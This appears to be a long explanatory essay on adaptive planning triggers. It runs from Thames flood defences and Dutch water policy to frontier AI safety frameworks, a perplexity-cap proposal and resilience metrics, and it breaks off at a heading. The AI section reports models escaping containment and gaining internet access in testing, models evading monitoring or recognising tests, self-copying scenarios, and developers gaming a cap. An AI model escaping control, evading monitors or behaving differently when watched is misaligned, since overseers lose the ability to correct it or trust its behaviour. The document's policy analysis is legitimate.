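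Overestimating the doubling time also makes a response late. A government that expects an indicator to double every six months, and sets its trigger at one eighth of the danger level, will plan on having 18 months to respond. If the indicator actually doubles every four months, it will reach the danger level after 12 months and 2.8 times that level after 18. It is safer to plan for the shortest doubling time that anyone can reasonably defend. The length of software tasks that AI systems can complete has been doubling at about these rates, so the same arithmetic applies to AI developers' own capability thresholds.

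Slow, steady change is much easier to handle. If an indicator rises by r a year and the response takes L years, the trigger must be no higher than D − rL, where D is the danger level. For a sea rising by 3.6 millimetres a year and a barrier that takes 30 years to build, the trigger must be at least about 11 centimetres below the danger level. Most experience with adaptive plans comes from water management, where the margins are of this kind.

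### False alarms and late responses

Lowering the trigger makes a late response less likely but causes more false alarms, in which a government pays for a response it did not need. Suppose a low trigger has a 40% chance of a false alarm and a 2% chance of a late response, while a high trigger has a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a late response. If a false alarm costs $10 million and a late response $100 million, the expected costs are $6 million for the low trigger and $21 million for the high one. With these probabilities, the low trigger has the lower expected cost whenever a late response costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a false alarm.

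Officials can often agree on that comparison without agreeing on exact losses. The error rates are harder to establish, particularly for an event that has never happened. A simple sum also leaves out the loss of trust after repeated false alarms, which may lead people to ignore later warnings.

Planners can ease the conflict by giving each part of the response its own trigger. Drafting rules and hiring staff might take the first 12 of the 18 months, and expensive measures the last six. With a six-month doubling time, the cheap preparation starts at one eighth of the danger level and the expensive measures at one half. A false alarm at the first trigger wastes only the preparation.

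### What an open option is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision is irreversible and more information is on the way, being able to choose later has a value of its own. For example, a coastal city might have to build a sea wall now, but not learn for 20 years whether the sea is rising slowly or fast. A high wall costs $1 billion today. A low wall costs $500 million, but if the sea rises fast, the city must replace it for $1.2 billion. If the city spends another $50 million now on stronger foundations for the low wall, it can raise that wall later for $600 million instead of replacing it.

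| What the city builds now | Total cost if the sea rises slowly | Total cost if it rises fast |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | $500 million | $1,700 million |
| Low wall on strong foundations | $550 million | $1,150 million |
| High wall | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |

If both futures are equally likely, the expected costs are $1,100 million, $850 million and $1,000 million. The option to raise the wall saves an expected $150 million compared with the next-best choice, after paying for the foundations. Strong foundations are cheapest on average if the chance of a fast rise is between about 8% and 75%, so advisers can disagree widely about that chance and still recommend the same wall. Minimax regret leads to the same choice.

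The calculation assumes that the city finds out in time whether the rise will be fast. Flexibility is worth much less if the evidence comes late. Suppose the rise is fast but the city notices too late, and a flood costs $2,000 million before the builders have finished. Strong foundations are then a better choice than the high wall only if the chance of a fast rise is below about 17%.

### Thames Estuary 2100

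The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that protects London from storm tides, shows how long a response to flood risk can take. Pressure for a barrier followed a catastrophic flood in 1953 (The Greenwich Wire, 2026). Officials chose the site in the late 1960s, work began in 1974, and the Queen opened the barrier in 1984. Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* explains that designers meant the barrier to last until 2030 and to withstand a flood with a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year.

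In 2012 the Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood risk in England, published a plan for London's future flood defences. It expected the sea to rise by roughly 0.9 metres by 2100, but also tested its options against a worst case in which the highest water levels rose by 2.7 metres. Research had lowered that worst case from 4.2 metres, which, according to PreventionWeb, meant that London was unlikely to need a barrage, a permanent barrier that shuts out the tide, this century. A government that had committed to a barrage before that research would probably have wasted much of the money.

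The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes how the agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, the number of barrier closures, the people and property at risk, and attitudes to flooding. The agency checks them every five years and revises the whole plan every ten. The required height of each defence stays fixed, and only the deadline for reaching it changes. The agency found that the sea at Southend had risen by about 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, compared with an average of 1.4 since 1911. It decided to plan for the highest official UK projection, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100.

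The first full review ended in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* give the new dates.

| Task | 2012 plan | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
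| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The agency kept the 2070 deadline but brought the choice forward by ten years to allow for planning and approval. In the formula, the danger date stayed the same, but L grew from 20 years to 30. The planning time for raising the downstream defences also grew, from five years to 10–15. Estimates of how long a response takes can therefore be as unreliable as forecasts of the hazard.

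The 2012 plan favoured two options, upgrading the barrier or building a new one further downstream at Long Reach. The review found the costs and benefits of all the options much closer together, so the Environment Agency kept all seven open. The drawback is that until it chooses, it needs rights to land for every option, in an estuary where land is in great demand.

In August 2026, the same month the agency published a summary of its next monitoring review, the Financial Times reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. According to The Greenwich Wire, the gates were closing more often than anticipated, and a new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. If those figures are right and construction takes the full 30 years, it would have to start between 2020 and 2030, so a decision in 2040 would come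 at least ten years too late. The budget would also be too low, since the Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the entire plan from 2023 to 2100, including a replacement barrier, at £16.2 billion.

The warning came from officials quoted in a newspaper, and the agency has not announced new deadlines. Still, the warning suggests that monitoring can work well while the deadlines it is supposed to inform lag behind. The plan is good evidence that an agency can keep revising its assumptions, but much weaker evidence that it can switch in time, because none of the main upgrade deadlines has arrived yet.

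### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands has built institutions for revising its water plans as evidence arrives. Floods from the sea or large rivers threaten two-thirds of the country. A commission set up in 2007 led to a Delta Act and a national Delta Programme for flood protection and fresh water. The programme's stated principle is to take the measures needed now while keeping enough options open for later. A Delta Commissioner reports to the cabinet every year, and officials re-examine the main decisions every six years.

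Adaptive plans also need people to monitor for change. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, a study of the Dutch case, examines who should monitor what, when and for whom. PBL (2016), the Dutch environmental assessment agency, recommended a group to look for relevant signals outside the Delta Programme, such as social and scientific changes. A Signal Group now issues advisory reports. After an outside evaluation, the programme added members from the national institutes for social research and public health, because changes in where people live can disrupt a water plan as much as changes in rainfall.

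The second six-year review began in mid-2023, and before it ended, every area expected to adjust its strategy. In *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, from the regional water authority HHNK, board member Jos Beemsterboer says investment in the IJsselmeer region and the river route that supplies it is the backbone of the future freshwater supply.

The Dutch have found it easier to notice change than to pay for the response. Alongside the 2026 Delta Programme, its commissioner, Co Verdaas, told the cabinet that it was increasingly clear what the country had to do. He then asked how it would organise and finance the work, and recommended that the government review both. The Netherlands had not settled these questions in advance, even though it had a dedicated law, a commissioner and regular reviews.

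### Noisy indicators

The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the year to mid-2014, the highest yearly average the Environment Agency wants if the gates are to stay reliable. The winter had been exceptionally wet, and Carbon Brief reported that 38 of the 43 closures by 18 February were to control river floods and only five were because of tides. Anyone using total closures as a trigger might have wrongly concluded that the sea had overwhelmed the barrier decades early. In 2021 the agency still found no statistically significant increase in closures, although officials now reportedly expect 50 a year by 2035.

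Counting tidal and river closures separately would remove much of this noise. Planners can also track the cause of a danger rather than the extremes it produces. For example, average sea level changes fairly smoothly, while severe storm tides are too rare to show a trend quickly. Planners could also wait until several readings agree, but the wait adds to L. If the Thames planners wait for five more years of sea-level data, the sea will rise less than two centimetres in that time at the recent rate. But if an indicator doubles every six months, waiting six months for confirmation halves the highest safe trigger.

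### Investments that close off options

People also build assuming that today's policy will last. Between 2009 and the 2021 review, the number of homes in the Thames plan's area grew by 17%. More homes raise the damage from any flood, and they can occupy land that a later defence would need. Dikes, pumps and barriers also make it harder for the government to change course, because their owners, staff and users would lose something if it did.

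Planners can include the cost of switching when they compare pathways, so that they fairly assess actions that look cheap but are expensive to abandon. They can also reserve land early and favour actions that later ones can build on, like the foundations in the sea-wall example. The Environment Agency has warned against ground-floor homes near the barrier, a modest restriction that leaves a larger margin for error about the tides.

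### Triggers that nobody acts on

A trigger is useful only if someone has the authority and money to respond when it is reached. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the more than 3,000 walls and embankments along the estuary, and other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. Participants at a roundtable described by ICE, the British professional body for civil engineers, discussed whether raising these defences would need new legislation and a special delivery body. If new legislation is needed, L should also include the time it takes to pass.

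An Act of 1879 provides one way round the problem by letting the agency do the work itself and recover the cost if an owner in London neglects a flood defence. Outside London, the agency has no express power to force maintenance. Governments can prepare other triggers in a similar way by naming who decides, setting money aside and obtaining permissions beforehand. They can also make the response automatic unless a minister publicly stops it and gives reasons. This makes inaction harder while still allowing the minister to stop a response to a false alarm.

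### Flexibility as an excuse for delay

Politicians can easily promise to monitor and decide later, and that promise can sound exactly like an adaptive plan. One way to tell them apart is to check what the government is spending to keep later options open. The city with strong foundations paid $50 million for its flexibility, whereas a city that builds nothing while it waits for better data has done nothing to secure later options. A serious plan also sets a date or an indicator level at which the decision must be made and specifies what planners expect to learn by then.

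Waiting is useful only if new information could improve the choice enough to justify the delay. In the sea-wall example, a city that already puts the chance of a fast rise above 75% should build the high wall now. The Thames decision may also be close to the point where waiting isn't worthwhile. The Environment Agency finds the balance of costs and benefits very similar for four of its options, so the second-best of them would probably be only slightly worse than the best. Waiting until 2040 to find the best one could leave London relying on an ageing barrier for a decade or more.

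## Thresholds and triggers in AI governance

The leading AI developers have published plans of this kind for their own models, called frontier safety frameworks, which set out which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. Capability tests are the signposts, capability levels are the triggers, and the safeguards are the prepared actions. Developers began writing these frameworks in 2023, before any law required them to. A framework's value depends largely on whether the company follows it when doing so is expensive.

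### What developers watch and promise

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company rewrote in February 2026, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company watches | Help with chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, openings for sabotage | Biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, ability to undermine human control |
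| Triggers | Capability thresholds, such as help with novel weapons | "High" and "Critical" capability | Critical Capability Levels, with earlier alert thresholds |
| Promised action | Publish assessments of the risk and plans for safeguards | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Review a safety case before release |
| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | Company governance bodies |

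A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones.

In all three cases, the company that bears the cost of a safeguard also decides whether it is needed. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, recommends what to do but does not make the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Outsiders can't always tell who does the assessment. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

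### Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold

A capability threshold is usually a description in words, so someone has to decide whether a set of test scores meets it, whereas anyone can check the reading on a sea-level gauge. OpenAI's highest tier for cyberattacks, for example, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

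OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, explains how the company decides. Before release, it runs automated tests with pass marks it chose in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, so OpenAI also consults experts and has people try to misuse the model. It then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. It treats test results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because the same model may later perform better with improved tools or prompts. OpenAI has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

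This last practice in effect lowers the trigger but produces more false alarms, which take substantial resources to handle here. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

Anthropic faced a similar judgement in November 2026. It already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower biology threshold, which covers help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. Tests give warning only if capability grows by less between tests than the margin between the warning level and the danger level. Google DeepMind's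 alert thresholds are meant to provide that margin, but a sudden improvement could still take a model past both levels.

The difficulty is greatest for loss of control. OpenAI's top tier for this risk describes a model so stealthy that monitoring, including of the reasoning it writes as it works, cannot reliably show whether it is evading human control. Monitoring therefore becomes a less reliable signpost as the danger approaches, and a developer would need to act at a lower tier, while monitoring still worked. However, OpenAI describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except for those on self-improvement.

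### What happened in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is reasonable for a company in a race, but crossing a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to stopping. In November, organisers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the decision among their reasons.

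The earlier commitments had exceptions too. Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic had allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a similar clause. An adaptive plan can sensibly take a rival's behaviour into account, but in both cases that behaviour can only loosen the requirements.

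OpenAI slowed down several times. By mid-August, an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal testing, and the company had found preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have Critical-level cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes both as signs of growing risk.

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it |
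|---|---|
| August: OpenAI pauses its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The containment failure and the evidence about Astra |
| 1 September: OpenAI designates Astra as Critical and requires stronger safeguards | Further cybersecurity tests |
| 20 September to 1 October: OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gains limited internet access |
| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in alignment tests |
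| November: Anthropic delays training its next model by six weeks | Concern about AI improving itself |

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the August pause. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports Anthropic's delay. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the shelved model fell short of company standards. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

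These decisions are evidence that developers will sometimes delay work to their own disadvantage, but they are weaker evidence that published triggers bind them. Only the first two clearly involved a capability threshold, and the others followed an accident, disappointing tests or a general concern. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. Anthropic's delay was longer, although it came after the company had withdrawn its promise to pause. A voluntary delay may reduce risk as much as a promised one, but competitors and governments can't count on it when they plan.

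OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the clearest case of a trigger working as intended. Astra was the first model the company designated as Critical, and it did so before release, as the framework required. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time of the 2025 rewrite, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The company had a signpost and a trigger, but when Astra approached the threshold about 16 months later, it had only partly prepared its response and was revising the framework itself.

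OpenAI has since made some of its responses to risk faster. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. An automatic stop works for internet access because a connection is easy to detect, but nobody has an equally clear signal for deception or skill at designing weapons.

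### Perplexity as a common limit

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as a way to keep people in control. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as a measure, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had done the week before.

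Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Let p₁ to p_N be the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next. Then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, its average loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.8. This means its average uncertainty is equal to that of a choice among 2.8 equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers measure perplexity after this stage and before reinforcement learning.

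Predicting text well requires knowledge of its subject, so perplexity tends to fall as models become more capable in general. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also captures gains from better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o was at about 0.90.

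The proposal leaves out most of what would make a limit enforceable. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They did say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

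### What perplexity misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate, but objected to using loss alone as a limit because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

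| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Such a limit could also push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

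Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's graph. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Pretraining then began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. A perplexity limit would have had little effect before GPT-5.3 but could have constrained OpenAI from then on.

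One rough estimate of how much a cap would slow progress comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which compared open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores rose about 52% as fast as those at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. If leading developers' unpublished models behaved the same way, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, because a cap would lead developers to put more effort into whatever it did not restrict.

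### How developers could game it

Perplexity per token also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would place Anthropic's closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this difference.

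Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a developer that trains a model never to use the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it might be extremely capable. An auditor would quickly spot that trick, but subtler versions could be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes in training. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

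A cap that worked would create another problem, which Larsen and colleagues call overhang. Developers would keep finding better methods that they couldn't fully use. If efficiency doubled every year, a developer that left the agreement after two years could get four times as much from the same computing power. Thieves could also pass the unused methods to developers outside the agreement.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates. They argue that even a temporary delay is useful, and that developers could amend a flawed standard once it existed. Their case is strongest if a perplexity limit is the first of several limits. If governments treated that limit as sufficient, developers could comply with it while continuing to advance their models through reinforcement learning.

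Kaplan prefers to watch capability after all training, whether models can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. These measures cover much more than perplexity does, but models that recognise they are being tested could undermine the monitoring tests, and developers would have to estimate the effect on research partly from their own records. Negotiators would also have to decide how to combine the measures. If crossing the threshold on any one of them triggered a halt, false alarms would be more common, but a halt that required all three could easily come too late.

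### When prevention fails

These triggers are all meant to prevent harm. Mengesha argues that frontier safety frameworks are strong on decisions inside one company but weak on what companies, governments and infrastructure operators should do together if prevention fails. The frameworks also treat each hazard separately. Mengesha's examples include a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is, and a cyberattack that disables safety systems at a biological laboratory. No developer's framework assigns responsibility for such cases across all the organisations involved.

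Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. Everyone benefits a little from preparation, but only a few have to slow down or keep spare capacity for it. Companies also have reason to keep their plans vague, because a precise public trigger would limit their freedom and weaken their position in negotiations.

Mengesha's proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent technical panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios. Frontier developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A standard format would let the registry compare the plans, find gaps and suggest changes. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. Sensitive plans could stay confidential.

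Suppose the scenario is that attackers take over an AI model that helps run a power grid. The filings might look like this.

| Who files | What would make them act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Confirmed takeover | Shut the model down within 1 hour |
| Grid operator | Notice from the developer | Take manual control within 12 hours |
| Cloud provider | Government order | Cut off the model's computing power |
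| Government agency | Power cuts to 100,000 homes | Issue the order |

Each plan is sensible alone, but together they could leave neither the model nor trained staff in control of the grid for up to 11 hours. If the developer's shutdown failed, the cloud provider would wait for an order that the agency would issue only after many homes had lost power. The organisations could fix both problems cheaply before a crisis, without having to agree on how likely the takeover is.

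### Making the plans credible

Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. An organisation could also post a bond and forfeit it if it failed to act once its trigger was met. The bond would have to be large. If acting costs C and the chance that the registry penalises inaction is q, a company that looks only at money will act when

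q × bond ≥ C

If a shutdown would cost a company $200 million and it has a 50% chance of forfeiting its bond for refusing to shut down, the bond must be at least $400 million for the expected penalty to match the cost of complying. Someone also has to establish that the trigger was met, and many capability thresholds are too vague for such a finding to hold up in court. Bonds would work better with observable triggers, such as an intrusion that outside investigators have confirmed.

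The registry has other weak points, several of which Mengesha acknowledges. The scenarios may be too narrow, or so numerous that nobody prepares properly for any of them. Organisations may file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out, which may give officials false confidence. Regulated companies could influence the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. Rewarding organisations for the quality of their plans encourages empty filings, so the registry should give more weight to performance in unannounced drills than to written plans.

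A minimal version would need only a set of scenarios, organisations willing to take part, a reviewing body and regular exercises. Mengesha expects even partial participation to help, because participants learn what the others would do. That seems right for infrastructure operators, who would want to know when a model they rely on might become unavailable. Comparison among participants could not fill the gaps left by developers that refused to join.

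### Whether statutes can adapt

A statute can make a framework binding, but legislators then have to decide how much detail to write into law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is partly meant to satisfy, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The developer sets the details and can revise them much faster than a legislature could amend an act. The developer can also weaken them if it publishes the change and its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model.

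California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By Faisal's account, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less. If his statement covers all the training that the law counts, the threshold misses some of the most capable models. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can change that number without new legislation.

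A legislature can also change its timetable, as the EU did with its AI Act. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier, on 27 July, and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of people, and that ban began to apply within about four months.

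The obligations were postponed because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, not because evidence showed that high-risk systems were safer than legislators had thought. As with the Thames defences, the planners had underestimated how long the response would take to prepare. The Environment Agency dealt with this by bringing a decision forward, whereas the EU delayed the protection.

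The Commission originally proposed something closer to an adaptive plan. The duties would have begun a set time after the standards were ready, and no later than the dates the EU eventually adopted. Legislators chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. A variable date would also have given some control over timing to the standards bodies, in which companies subject to the duties take part.

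## What resilience is and how it is measured

When a safeguard arrives late or fails, the damage depends on how well a hospital, a power grid or a society withstands the shock and recovers. Ecologists, engineers and disaster planners have studied that ability for half a century, but they use "resilience" for two different properties, and a change that improves one can weaken the other.

### Speed of return and size of shock

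The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling introduced the distinction between stability and resilience in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973). He used "stability" for a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance and "resilience" for its ability to absorb change and persist. Other researchers later called both properties resilience, so Holling gave each its own name in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). Engineering resilience is mainly how fast a system returns to its former state, and ecological resilience is how large a shock it can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system.

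A ball in a bowl illustrates two kinds of resilience. The steepness of the sides determines how quickly the ball returns to the bottom after a small push, and the distance to the rim determines how hard a push would send it into another bowl. Anyone who assumes there is only one bowl will measure only how quickly the ball returns.

Wild herds on the grasslands of eastern and southern Africa used to graze intensely and then move on. One kind of grass there had deep roots and survived drought, while another grew faster and tasted better to animals but died in dry years. The bursts of heavy grazing held back the fast-growing grasses, so both kinds survived. When ranchers kept cattle on the land at steady, moderate numbers, production rose and varied less, but the fast-growing grasses crowded out the deep-rooted ones. A drought that the old grassland would have survived could then turn the ranch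 into scrub, and the grass may never return because the soil changes too.

Holling saw the same pattern in forests and fisheries, and concluded that reducing the variability of a living system inevitably reduces its resilience. He also cited the range of internal temperatures that animals can survive. The range is about 40°C for cold-blooded land animals, 30°C for cold-blooded water animals and 20°C for birds and mammals, which regulate their temperature closely. A few case histories and three groups of animals are weak evidence that the loss is inevitable. Birds and mammals have also flourished despite their narrower range, so tight control can be worth the lost resilience as long as the control is dependable.

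### Robustness and risk reduction

In engineering, robustness is the ability of a structure or network to keep working during a shock. Some engineers measure it as the lowest level that performance reaches, according to *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023). Resilience also includes recovery and adaptation. If an earthquake destroys a bridge and ferries carry its traffic the next morning, the transport system was resilient even though the bridge was not robust.

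Risk reduction starts from a particular hazard. Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues (2016), in *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters*, give a common formula:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × consequence

A town that builds a levee and halves the chance of a flood has halved its flood risk, but it will not necessarily recover any faster from the floods that still come. The levee may even make recovery harder if people feel safe enough to build more houses behind it, and it does not help in a cyberattack. Reducing risk and building resilience overlap when a measure limits the consequences of a hazard, as a well-trained rescue service does.

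### The area under normal performance

In 2003 the earthquake engineer Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed what became the standard measure. Let Q(t) be a system's performance at time t, as a percentage of normal. If the shock comes at t₀ and recovery is complete at t₁, then

loss of resilience = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

On a graph, this is the area between normal performance and actual performance. Suppose a storm cuts a water network's output by 40 percentage points, and repair crews restore it in a straight line over 10 days. The area is a triangle:

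½ × 40 × 10 = 200 point-days

| Initial drop | Recovery time | Loss of resilience |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 10 days | 200 point-days |
| 20 points | 10 days | 100 point-days |
| 40 points | 5 days | 100 point-days |
| 20 points | 5 days | 50 point-days |

The measure puts strength and repair on one scale, so the water company can compare stronger pipes with more repair crews. Halving either the drop or the recovery time halves the loss, and halving both cuts it to a quarter.

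Researchers still use this area. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026), for example, includes it alongside the ratio of actual to expected performance. Over the 10 days after the storm, the network delivers 80% of its normal output, a ratio of 0.8. Over 30 days, the ratio is 0.93, so analysts can compare ratios only if they cover the same length of time.

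### What the area leaves out

Different disasters can have the same area. An 80-point drop that lasts 5 days and a 4-point drop that lasts 100 days both add up to a loss of 200 point-days if recovery is steady. A hospital could manage the smaller drop by postponing some appointments, but it would have to turn emergency patients away during the larger one. The triangle also fits only if recovery begins at once. If the water network stays 40 points down for five days before repairs start, the loss doubles to 400 point-days.

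Some of this is easy to fix by reporting more than one number. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, recommends using four kinds of measure together: the depth of the drop, its duration, the area, and the rates of decline and recovery.

A harder problem is that the area measures the loss from one shock and does not show how close the system came to a threshold. The cattle ranch would score very well until a drought turned it into scrub. The formula would then have no recovery date, and the calculated loss would keep growing with the length of the measurement period.

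### Scoring places before a disaster

A performance curve also can't be recorded until a disaster happens. To identify beforehand which places would cope badly, officials use indexes that combine measurable traits such as income, hospital beds and car ownership into one score. The Baseline Resilience Index for Communities (BRIC), one of the most cited, gives US counties a score from 0 to 5. Its designers rescaled each of 36 measures using the lowest and highest county values, averaged the measures within five categories (social, economic, institutional, infrastructure and community) and added the five averages.

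These indexes can include things that no performance curve would show, such as how much people trust their leaders. But their designers have to decide how much each trait matters. BRIC weights its five categories equally, which is itself a judgement, though few users will notice it. The scores are also relative, so a county can rise in the index because conditions elsewhere got worse. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) applies a prototype index of countries' resilience to AI risks to Australia and has a similar difficulty, because it has no baseline for deciding how much resilience would be enough.

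The choice of measures can considerably change how places are classified. Researchers at the US standards institute NIST found nearly 4,000 indicators in 56 frameworks and picked out 18 in common use. In *Validating Commonly Used Indicators for Community Resilience Measurement*, Gu, Dillard and colleagues then sorted about 3,000 counties into four groups of similar places, once with each of three sets of measures. Two of the sets represented the same 18 indicators in different ways, and 83% of counties fell into the same group under both. The third set replaced some of them with less common measures, such as the share of mobile homes, and only 36% of counties stayed in the same group under all three.

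### Whether the scores predict anything

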